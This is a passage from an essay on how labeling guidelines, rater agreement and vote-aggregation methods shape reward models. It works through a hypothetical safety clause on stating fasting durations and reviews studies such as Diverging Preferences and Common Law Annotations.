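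The researchers link the rise to two changes. From the second set on, raters had to write out each argument premise by premise and name or describe its pattern of reasoning. For the third set, the project defined more exactly which claims counted as controversial content about the two topics, and agreement rose more sharply. Raters had previously been unsure whether to include more abstract political claims, so the new definition narrowed the task, and the higher alpha applies to that narrower task.

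Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the later fall to Annotator 1, whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and whom they left out of the final labeling. Their own figures fit that explanation poorly. In the fourth set, Annotators 1 and 3 agreed with a kappa of 0.746. If that value and the alpha of 0.310 describe the same labels, most of the disagreement must have been between Annotator 2 and the other two. Annotator 1's written arguments may still have been bad, but judging by the labels alone, Annotator 2 would have looked like the outlier. The sets are also so small that, if both labels were about equally common, the fall in alpha from 0.454 to 0.310 amounts to disagreement on about four more tweets out of 40.

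In the project on psychological defences (strategies people use to protect themselves from distress), two raters assigned one of nine labels to each message from a person seeking support. They labeled four rounds of ten dialogues, and after each round the team reviewed the disagreements and updated its codebook. Kappa was 0.496 in the first round, then 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. Agreement fell in the second round, after the team introduced a simplified evaluation protocol. Raters may need a round of practice before a revision helps, but the drop could also be chance variation between small batches.

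Because the same two people took part in every round, the gain could come from a better codebook or from the raters learning how each other thinks. Na and colleagues report a kappa of 0.639 in the main labeling of 200 dialogues, so most of the improvement lasted. But both raters worked with suggestions from the same AI tool, which may have made their labels more similar.

To separate these causes, a project could give the old guideline to one group of new raters and the final version to another, then have both groups label the same fresh items without meetings. A difference in agreement between the groups would show the effect of the text. If experienced raters using the final version agreed more than new raters using the same version, the extra agreement would come from familiarity or from discussions in meetings. Comparing agreement only on items that both versions cover would remove the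 effect of narrower scope.

Pastor and Oostdijk's final labeling comes closest to such a test. Five raters labeled 1,482 tweets, with at least three labels per tweet, and alpha was 0.516. The researchers had tried the guideline on new people before this phase, so the improvement probably did not depend entirely on the original volunteers. However, they also used that trial to pick the best raters, and the five discussed a shared reference set before continuing.

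Revising a guideline until agreement rises also favours rules that are easy to check. The strict fasting sentence is easy to check because anyone can see whether a response contains a number of days, while urging is partly a matter of tone. A team that judged its drafts by kappa might adopt the strict reading for that reason alone.

### What labeling projects can borrow from courts

Courts have long dealt with general rules that leave cases open, and several of their practices would help here, including precedent. If adjudicators keep a log of rulings with the facts of each item, the next fasting dispute gets the same answer unless someone can name a relevant difference. The answer then no longer depends on which third rater is assigned. The drawback is that an early ruling, perhaps made in a hurry about an unusual item, shapes later ones. Two teams that start with different cases may develop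 different rules from the same clause.

Lawyers also have canons of interpretation, which are standing rules for reading legal texts. One is to give words their ordinary meaning, which favours the lenient reading because stating a fact is not encouraging anything in everyday speech. The rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, also favours the lenient reading if a labeling project applies it to the model's response. Reading a clause by its purpose favours the strict reading if the purpose is to protect people at risk. Because canons can conflict, they are most useful if the project ranks them before any dispute arises, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

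Judges in higher courts usually give reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and in many courts a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. A labeling project could adopt a modest version of these practices by writing a paragraph of reasons for each ruling that changes the guideline and letting raters contest the ruling without risking their pay. Someone other than the author of the ruling should review the objection.

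The comparison with courts fails in several ways. Parties to a lawsuit argue for their own interests, but the two raters have no personal stake in fasting, and the users who do are absent. Courts are at least formally separate from the legislature, whereas the same small team may write a clause, rule on it, amend it and decide which raters keep their jobs. People outside the company usually can't read the rulings. Calling such a ruling a "precedent" can make a business decision seem more authoritative than the procedure justifies.

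When the guideline changes, a labeling project is free to correct old labels and generally should. Courts are reluctant to reopen settled cases when the law changes, partly because people have relied on the outcome, but nobody relies on an old training label in that way.

The other large difference is that a lower court can read a higher court's reasons and apply them to new facts, while an ordinary reward model receives only the labels. The policy lead's reasoning about hunger strikers will affect the model only if raters label enough examples in which her reasoning and the guideline's literal wording lead to different labels.

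### Keeping the first labels

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice risks and act on them safely. To check its automated scoring, three people independently labeled each of 251 samples. Reviewers then decided the unresolved cases and recorded the final labels separately, leaving the original labels unchanged. Other projects could keep both sets of labels with little extra work.

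As a result, the published agreement figures describe the raters' votes before anyone ruled on their disputes. Alpha was 0.742 over the 243 samples that the researchers kept. All three raters agreed on 165 of these samples, split two to one on 67, and each chose a different label on 11.

Shang and colleagues dropped the other eight samples, four because the user's request was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. The last four resemble the fasting response. Flagging these four instead, as Hazra and colleagues did with their ambiguous items, would have preserved more information and still let the researchers exclude them from the scores.

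For each item, a project should store every rater's first label and reason, the version of the guideline in force at the time, the final label, and who decided it and why. A prescriptive project should still train on the final label, but the first labels show whether a ruling corrected one rater's mistake or overrode four raters in ten. They also let the team reopen the fasting question without paying for all the labels again.

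Labels collected before the ruling are the most valuable, because lenient raters who have since learned the guideline's new sentence will mark a violation on the first attempt.

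## Reducing several labels to one

Most projects don't have time to adjudicate every dispute, so they settle at least some with a fixed rule. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews how researchers built text datasets up to late 2022. Of the papers that had to reduce several labels to one, 34% reported majority vote, in 14% someone decided items by hand, 1% used a statistical model of the raters, and 46% did not make their method clear.

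### Slips cancel out, but readings don't

Majority vote gives an item the label that most of its raters chose. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), it can work quite well when most raters are accurate and about equally so. Suppose all raters read a clause the same way and each slips independently on 5% of items. Raters will seldom make the same slip, so the majority of three raters is wrong on only 0.7% of items, and the majority of five on 0.1%.

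On the fasting clause there are no slips to cancel. If three raters come from the original pool of 60 strict and 40 lenient readers, the strict label wins with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The probability that a panel has the same majority as the pool is 0.683 with five raters and 0.846 with 25. But a larger panel's label isn't necessarily more correct. If the company had meant the clause leniently, using 25 raters instead of three would raise the share of wrong labels from 65% to 85%.

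With five raters per item, about 32% of fasting items still get the lenient label, because each item has its own panel. To pool the votes on all fasting items and give every item the winning label, someone would first have to notice that these items depend on the same clause. That person could instead ask the guideline's writers what they meant.

### Stricter voting rules

Some projects require more than a bare majority. A supermajority rule might allow one dissenting rater out of five, and a unanimity rule allows none. These projects drop items that don't reach the required level of agreement.

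The table shows how each rule affects the fasting items and the reward model. As in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, each item compares a response that gives the figure with one that leaves it out. The last column shows how much higher the response without the figure scores.

| Rule | Fasting items kept | Strict share of the resulting labels | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, every label used | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
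| Majority of three | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of 25 | 100% | 85% | 1.71 |
| At least four of five | 42% | 79% | 1.35 |
| Five of five | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

Reducing each item to its five-rater majority before training raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.77, so the reward model overstates the raters' agreement. The unanimity rule, which was meant to keep only reliable data, drops about 91% of the fasting items and exaggerates the majority on the rest. All five raters are strict with probability 0.6⁵ and all lenient with probability 0.4⁵, so the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the gap is five times as large as the one from individual labels.

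Keeping only the items that raters label unanimously makes more sense for a test than for training data. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ignore a user's stored preferences when they don't suit the situation, such as a taste for jokes when the user is writing to a court clerk. Three of the researchers independently labeled whether each preference suited each situation, and they removed the 5.7% of candidates on which they disagreed. The removed cases included distinctive formatting styles, which may help one reader but seem out of place in a formal letter to another. Yoon and colleagues argue that such borderline cases would make a model's errors hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, applied 41% of the preferences it should have suppressed, and the filter makes it harder to attribute that result to doubtful labels.

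The three raters differed in age and cultural background, but as co-authors they may still share a reading that others would dispute. The 94.3% also overstates how clear such questions usually are, because the researchers had already cut the situations from 49 to 39, removing ones like negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where judgments could depend on the relationship. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture informal or socially delicate communication.

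A benchmark can leave out questions that have no agreed answer. If training data leaves out such questions, for example about fasting, the reward model has to score responses to them using what it learned from other items. Klie and colleagues prefer improving a guideline to discarding its edge cases.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tests unanimity filtering on a small scale, in training data for grammar correction. Three language models compared pairs of corrections, and only pairs with a unanimous verdict went into the training set. People then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' verdict matched it on 24 of 31 kept pairs (77%) and 11 of 19 discarded pairs (58%). The match rate was higher for kept pairs, as expected, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance. The people reached no consensus on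 the other 19 kept pairs, although all three models had agreed on them.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979, Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that estimates each rater's accuracy and the correct labels at the same time, without gold items. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has a fixed chance of reporting it correctly. With two labels, each rater has two accuracy rates, one for violations and one for acceptable items.

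*DAiSEE* (2016), which used the model to label video clips by how engaged the viewer seemed, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the raters' labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these estimates as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, now giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

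For step 3, *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a simple two-label formula. Let V be the probability of the labels an item received if it is truly a violation, and A their probability if it is truly acceptable. Each is a product with one factor per rater. The probability that the item is a violation is then

q = V / (V + A)

The formula removes the influence of raters who click at random, without anyone having to identify them in advance. A rater who marks half of all items as violations, regardless of content, contributes a factor of 0.5 to both V and A, and the two factors cancel.

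It handles a minority reading badly. Suppose three strict and two lenient raters label 100 items, of which 40 are clear violations, 40 are clearly acceptable and 20 depend on the fasting clause. Each rater mislabels about 5% of items by mistake. In the first step, the strict raters outvote the lenient ones on nearly all the fasting items, so the provisional list has about 60 violations. Strict raters marked about 95% of these. Lenient raters marked about 38 of the 40 clear violations but only one of the 20 fasting items, so their estimated accuracy on violations is 39/60, or 65%. All five raters are about 95% accurate on acceptable items.

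For a fasting item with the usual three-to-two vote,

V = 0.95³ × 0.35² ≈ 0.105

A = 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.0001

and q is about 0.999. A vote that split three to two has become near certainty. Further rounds hardly change the estimates, because the lenient raters keep missing the same "violations".

If the project reuses these accuracy rates on later items, the lenient raters can be overruled even when they are in the majority. For a fasting item that one strict rater marks and two lenient raters pass, V is 0.95 × 0.35², or 0.116, and A is 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.045, so the model gives a 72% probability of a violation. The lenient raters also lose influence on clauses they interpret the same way as everyone else, because one rate covers all violations.

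The model estimates the true labels and error rates that best explain the votes, without access to the guideline, so it can easily treat a consistent minority as raters with a high error rate. If a policy lead has ruled for the strict reading, discounting the lenient raters on fasting items is correct, but only because of the ruling, which is enough to label those items without the model. If three of the five raters had been lenient, the same procedure would have favoured the lenient reading just as confidently.

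*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of how labeling projects manufacture agreement, lists a "soft" version of Dawid-Skene among methods that estimate a distribution over labels. But passing on the unrounded q doesn't solve this problem, because q measures confidence in a single true label rather than the share of people who hold each reading. That is why q is 0.999 in the example.

The estimated error rates can still help a project find an ambiguous clause. About 19 of a lenient rater's 21 apparent misses would be fasting items, a pattern anyone would see by listing the misses side by side. Estimating error rates takes more data when there are more labels, because each rater has a separate probability for each combination of true and reported label, which makes 100 probabilities for ten labels.

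### Split votes in two preference datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of how common split votes are in chatbot data. They obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only in aggregated form.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four raters judged each pair. They chose the better response or a tie, and marked whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers turned these scores into preferences, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant.

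A pair of responses counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. If a significant preference is required on each side, the figures are 11% and 15%, so which dataset has more disagreement depends on the definition. HelpSteer2's original release left out about 2,000 pairs with high disagreement, so it contained less disagreement than the raters had reported.

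Zhang and colleagues then sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which they developed from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers tested the scheme by labeling another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
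| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error, with more than 75% influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The table is good evidence of where the responses differed but weaker evidence that each rater would defend their choice, because the researchers inferred the causes from the pairs themselves. A rater may have picked the longer answer out of habit and might pick the shorter one next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the objection more generally, arguing that some labels reflect a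 stable preference, some a weak one that depends on context, and some none at all. It argues that a project should find out which kinds it has before choosing how to combine them.

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) tested minority labels more directly, on 100 disputed posts from each of two datasets, one of them about sexism. An expert judged most of the minority labels valid, meaning that there was a logical justification for them, and counted the rest as noise. However, a rater can choose a label by mistake that someone else could defend, so this method probably undercounts mistakes. Asking the same raters to label the posts again would give a better estimate.

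### What the reward models learned from the split votes

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset, some on majority labels and some on every individual label, and tested them on 500 new pairs. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on individual labels. The difference is in the same direction as in the calculation for the fasting items, where voting also increased the model's confidence.

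But models trained on the individual labels didn't learn which pairs were contested. The researchers measured how well a small score gap identified diverging pairs using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the one trained on individual labels scored 0.438. Two much larger reward models, among the best available at the time, scored 0.494 and 0.400.

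The fasting calculation assumes that the reward model is trained on many nearly identical items and learns their 60/40 split. In real data almost every pair is new, so the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree. Keeping all the labels seems to have made these models less confident in general without making them any better at predicting disagreement.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish unanimous raters from evenly split ones. This is close to true of how the tested models behaved on new pairs, but it goes too far as a claim about the formula. When training uses individual labels, an even split gives a reward gap of zero and unanimity gives a large one.

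### Predicting the disagreement

A reward model can predict how scores vary between people instead of predicting a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each response a mean and a variance. The model uses these to calculate a distribution for the difference between two responses' scores, and from that, how many raters should call the pair a tie, prefer one response slightly, or prefer one significantly. They trained the model to match these predictions to the raters' labels. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model that predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5.

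The mean-and-variance model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model of score shares reached 0.648. Both were about as good as the ordinary reward models at picking the response that raters preferred. The researchers suggest using such models to find divisive pairs, which would be cheaper than paying several raters to label every pair. With these AUROC scores, a model could help choose which pairs deserve extra raters, but it would miss too many divisive pairs to replace the raters.

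*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. It starts with soft labels, which record the share of raters who preferred each response. Using soft labels alone changes little, because a soft label of 0.6 in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the same gap of 0.41 as the individual labels. The model still can't represent a large difference in quality that people strongly disagree about.

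Adding a variance lets the model express this, but comparisons alone cannot determine its size. If r(A) and r(B) are the mean scores and s(A) and s(B) the standard deviations, the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged. A 60/40 split fits a gap of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1, and equally well a gap of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10.

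Fang and colleagues prove that two further yes-or-no judgments about each response solve the problem. One is whether the response's quality exceeds a lower threshold, and the other is whether it exceeds a higher one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions are more spread out. Fang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat the alternatives on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that it also improved the language models trained with it.

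The existing datasets had no such threshold judgments, so the researchers took them from other reward models and language-model judges' scores. The estimated amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on these models, not only on the raters. A normal distribution also has a single peak, but the fasting raters form two groups. A large variance would show the developer that the response is divisive, but not that 60 people hold one reading and 40 the other.

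### A model for each rater, group or jury

Researchers who call their approach perspectivism keep every rater's labels and try to model the different points of view. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) surveys 37 papers of this kind. Some of the systems it describes predict each rater's label separately, and others predict the labels of a group. For one dataset of tweets about Brexit, three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three researchers with Western backgrounds labeled hate speech, so that a model could learn the view of the people such speech targets.

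Predicting how an individual rater will label requires many labels from that rater. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, MultiPref's raters labeled about 225 examples each and HelpSteer2's about 75. A clause that matters for 1% of items would have come up about twice for the average MultiPref rater and less than once for the average HelpSteer2 rater, too few times to learn how any one rater interprets it.

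Groups provide more data, but members of a demographic group may not interpret the guidelines the same way. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A single model for women would therefore hide a lot of disagreement among them. Grouping people by how they label would suit the fasting clause better, because it could put strict readers together regardless of gender or politics.

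In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed an approach in which the developer specifies who should sit on a jury, and a model of individual raters predicts how that jury would vote. For the fasting item, a developer might want doctors, people who have recovered from eating disorders, and people who fast for religious reasons. The number of seats each group gets could decide the label, just as the choice of raters can in any vote. But the developer has to write down the jury's composition, so others can object to it.

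### Acting on one answer

The case for preserving disagreement rests on both fairness and information. *The Consensus Trap* argues that majority vote silences minorities in tasks such as judging safety, where no universal truth exists. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that aggregation determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system.

Preserving disagreement may also produce better models, although the evidence is less clear than it looks. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same ratings processed in five ways, including taking the majority vote, keeping only unanimous items and keeping every rating. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. But it also left about three times as many training examples, since each item had 3.1 raters on average, and the extra data may account for some of the gain. Low toxicity is also a single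 standard, and a model can score well on it while being too cautious for some people.

Frenda and colleagues cite another study in which models trained on majority labels did very poorly on texts that had divided the raters. The test itself can account for part of such a failure. For example, a model that followed the strict reading perfectly would match the majority of five raters on only 68% of fasting items.

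The main objection is that a deployed system still has to act. When a user asks how long a person can fast, the response either gives a number or doesn't, and a distribution over labels doesn't settle which. The developer could have the model answer at random in the raters' proportions, but then two users with the same question would get different treatment for no reason. The developer could instead have the model refuse whenever any rater objects, which is one of the consistent policies for divided cases that Zhang and colleagues mention. With five raters from the original pool, that rule would mark 99% of fasting items as violations, so in practice the developer would be adopting the strict reading.

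This objection is strong for a clause in a safety policy but weak for much of the disagreement among raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause of that disagreement, and a chatbot can give short answers to people who like them and long answers to others. Averaging those preferences would lose the difference between the two groups for no benefit. Adapting to the user is much harder with questions about fasting, because the model usually can't tell whether the person asking has an eating disorder.

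For the fasting clause, the individual labels are most useful before training, while the guideline's writers are still deciding how to interpret it. The split may also suggest a response the raters never saw, such as one that gives both the figure and the warning signs. Once the writers have decided and the project has corrected its old labels, majority vote can deal with the remaining slips.

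## Testing whether agreement comes from shared values or from training

After a ruling and a round of retraining, a team may agree on nearly every item, including those about fasting. James and He et al. take high agreement as a sign that the guideline is clear. But an agreement coefficient can't support the conclusion that the raters think alike about fasting, let alone that people in general do.

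The team's raters may agree because of shared values, meaning that they already held the view the guideline states and would have given the same labels without it. They may also agree because of training, having learned the rule from the guideline text, feedback on gold items or meetings. Training can persuade raters, so that they come to share the value behind the rule, or they may comply without being persuaded.

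### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Prediction if raters already shared the value | Prediction if training produced the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask raters for their own views before training | They agree about as often as they do later | They split, and agree only after training |
| Train a second team separately | The teams agree, although their trainers never conferred | The teams agree only where their trainers taught the same reading |
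| Give a newcomer only the document | The newcomer labels like the team | The newcomer differs wherever the team relies on something unwritten |
| Present cases the guideline doesn't cover | Agreement stays high | Agreement falls towards its level before training |

Asking raters for their views before training is the most direct test, and the project has only one chance to do it. If 95 of 100 untrained raters think the model should withhold the fasting figure, two raters picked at random already agree about 90% of the time, so training can account for little of their later agreement.

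To form the second team, the project should split one pool of raters at random. Otherwise, a difference between the teams may only reflect who was hired. InstructGPT's held-out raters, for instance, came from the same vendors as the screened raters but skipped the screening, so the two groups differed in selection and not clearly in training. Training also includes instructions that don't appear in the guidelines, and even one sentence of these can change many labels. In *Exposía* (2026), a dataset for teaching academic writing, two groups of raters had the same guidelines, but the researchers told only one group to resolve doubts in the student's favour, because grades were at stake.

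The newcomer test is hard to interpret when the newcomer agrees. Almost any careful reader would reach the strict label from the sentence "Stating how long a person can fast counts as encouragement, even without urging", whatever they think of it. The test distinguishes what the document contains from what only the team knows, but it can't show whether the newcomer agreed because the document was clear or because they shared the team's values.

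Cases outside the guideline are useful because raters have to rely on their own judgment, but their training can still influence their answers. Suppose a user asks how little water a wrestler can drink before a weigh-in, and the guideline covers food but not fluids. Raters who learned the fasting rule together may all extend it to water by analogy, so the project also needs answers from people who have never seen the guideline.

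### Asking each rater two questions

A project can get a better idea of raters' own views by asking each rater both "What does the guideline require?" and "What do you think?"

Suppose the company trains all 100 raters on the strict sentence. All of them then answer that the guideline requires a violation label, but only 75 think the model should withhold the figure. Two raters drawn at random would always agree about what the guideline requires, but would agree about whether the model should withhold the figure only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). If only 55 had favoured withholding it before training, 20 more now do. Some of them may have found the training convincing. Others may be telling the company what it wants to hear, or may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons, so the company should also ask an untrained comparison group about withholding the figure, both before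 and after the training.

The second question needs careful wording because "Is this response harmful?" and "Should the model give this response?" can have different answers. A rater may find the figure harmless and still think a company is right to forbid it. Raters should also be able to answer anonymously.

OpenAI used a more detailed form of the second question in a study of public views. After participants ranked responses to a prompt, they saw six criteria that a response might meet and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria. For the fasting response, ratings of "gives a number of days" and "describes warning signs" could show whether two people who both reject it do so for the same reason. OpenAI did not show the added criteria to other participants, which kept one person's idea from influencing the rest. Each added criterion therefore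 has only one rating, so agreement on it can't be measured.

### The effect of a detailed guideline

Röttger's experiment is good evidence that a guideline can create agreement. Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other a full guideline.

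| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because raters were assigned to groups at random, the personal-judgment group shows roughly how much the guideline group would have agreed if asked for their own views. Values the raters already shared therefore can't explain the guideline group's kappa of 0.78. The published figures imply that the more common label made up about 80% of ratings in the first two groups and about 83% in the third, so the guideline group didn't reach that kappa by giving nearly every post the same label.

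However, the researchers chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so people giving their own views would probably have agreed more on a random sample. The researchers point out that datasets of clear cases can reach very high agreement with minimal guidelines.

The guideline group was also told to "disregard any feelings" about whether they personally found a post hateful, while the short-definition group was not. The rise from 0.15 to 0.78 is thus the combined effect of the guideline and that sentence. The guideline probably caused most of the rise, since telling raters to ignore their feelings doesn't tell them what counts as hateful, but only a fourth group, given the short definition and the extra sentence, could confirm this.

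The experiment doesn't show whether the guideline persuaded anyone. Its raters were asked to set their feelings aside, and nobody asked them afterwards what those feelings were. The researchers could have asked the guideline group the first group's question about a new set of posts. A kappa near 0.78 would have suggested that the guideline had persuaded them, and one near 0.20 that they were merely complying with it.

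### Two teams trained on opposite readings

The fasting example shows that a team's internal agreement is weak evidence about its values. Suppose a company randomly splits a pool of raters into two teams and trains one on the strict reading and the other on the lenient one. Both teams label the same 100 items, and every rater applies their team's reading without error. On either reading, 30 items are unsafe and 50 are safe. The labels for the other 20 depend on how the fasting clause is read.

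| | Lenient team: violation | Lenient team: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict team: violation | 30 | 20 |
| Strict team: no violation | 0 | 50 |

Within each team, every rater gives the same labels, so kappa is 1. Between the teams, raw agreement is 0.80. The strict team marks half the items as violations and the lenient team marks 30%, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, and

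κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The random split gave the two teams a similar mix of opinions about fasting. Members of each team agree with each other on every item, yet the two teams give opposite labels to every fasting item. The agreement score of 0.60 between the teams would be acceptable under some guides, although the teams disagree on all 20 fasting items and agree on the other 80.

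If both trainers had taught the strict reading, kappa between the teams would also have been 1, without any change in the raters' opinions. Two trainers drawn at random from the original 100 raters would teach the same reading 52% of the time, so agreement between randomly formed teams is only weak evidence of shared values. Disagreement between them is strong evidence that training matters.

### Six pairs of researchers and one dataset

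Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Common Law Annotations*, but without assigning the readings. Twelve researchers, working in six pairs (Groups 1 to 6), rated replies from GPT-3 and other chatbots in short conversations. All the pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities, which they scored from 1 to 5: appropriateness (how well a reply fits the context), information content, and humanlikeness (whether a person could have produced the reply).

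Each pair discussed its approach, labeled 50 items independently and met again to settle the differences. The target was an average kappa of 0.7. After several rounds, each pair labeled 400 items and wrote its rules down as a guideline. Lee and colleagues compare the process to common law, in which courts build up rules from individual cases and the rules of different countries drift apart.

The pairs in Groups 1 and 2 relabeled the same 50 items in a new order until they reached the target, and only then moved on to new items. Agreement fell for both pairs on the new items, because these raised questions they had not yet settled. The training explanation predicts this drop. The other four pairs got new items in every round, and none reached 0.7.

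Researchers in Groups 1 and 2 agreed more with their partners than with the other pair. The same tended to happen elsewhere, sometimes by a wide margin. In one round, a Group 5 researcher's kappas for information content were only 0.01 to 0.09 with the four members of Groups 3 and 6, but 0.39 with a member of Group 4.

The guidelines show why. Group 1 scored information by how specific a reply was, and Group 2 by its length and correctness. Groups 3 and 6 counted new information in the reply alone. Groups 4 and 5 read the reply together with the conversation and gave a relevant reply at least 3, even if it added nothing new. These four groups split the same way on humanlikeness. A reply that copied an earlier line of the conversation word for word could score high in Groups 3 and 6 but scored low in Groups 4 and 5.

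Such differences can reverse a conclusion. Of the ten sources of replies the study compared, GPT-3 had the highest average information score in Group 4 (4.31) and tied for the lowest in Group 3 (2.77).

Researchers in different pairs, however, agreed relatively well on appropriateness. All six pairs independently chose to judge it by whether a reply made sense and was relevant, and GPT-3 ranked first for it in five of the six groups. This agreement seems to come from something the researchers shared before they began, although that may be the ordinary meaning of "appropriate" rather than a value.

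### What the written guidelines passed on

Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. To qualify, workers had to reach an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task. The table shows agreement among the workers.

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guideline | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
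| Both using Group 2's guideline | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using Group 1's, one using Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guideline, average for Groups 3–6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On average, workers agreed more when they used the same guideline, and the gap was smallest for appropriateness among Groups 3 to 6. The researchers read this as further evidence of divergence, but some results don't fit the pattern. Workers using Group 5's guideline agreed with those using Group 6's on appropriateness with a kappa of 0.57, higher than the agreement within either set of workers (0.38 and 0.47). On information content, Group 1's workers agreed less with each other than with Group 2's.

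Much of the average gap in Groups 3 to 6 also comes from Group 4, whose workers agreed unusually well. Without Group 4, average agreement on information content is no higher for workers with the same guideline (0.23) than for workers with different ones (0.26). On humanlikeness, workers with the same guideline still agree more (0.30 versus 0.23), but the gap is smaller.

Within groups, most workers agreed poorly on two of the three qualities, even though they had passed a trial and had the researchers' rules in front of them. The researchers in Groups 4 and 5 had scored information content in similar ways, but workers using those two guidelines agreed on it with a kappa of only 0.17. The written guidelines seem to have left out part of the researchers' understanding. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between individual workers, since only three qualified for Group 1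 and four for Group 2.

The study has other limits. All twelve researchers were co-authors, and they labeled only English dialogue. They discussed their approach before labeling anything, so we don't know how each would have labeled alone, and some pairs may have been alike from the start. More importantly for the question of values, "information content" is hardly a moral matter. The study shows how separate teams can come to measure different things under the same name, as happens when two teams enforce different policies under the words "encourage dangerous dieting".

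Lee and colleagues cite a similar case from *SummEval*, an earlier study of how to evaluate summaries. The crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other and the experts agreed well with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

Another comparison is more reassuring. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups judge 209 pairs of model responses. One group was made up of highly educated internal raters who had been through several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other didn't.

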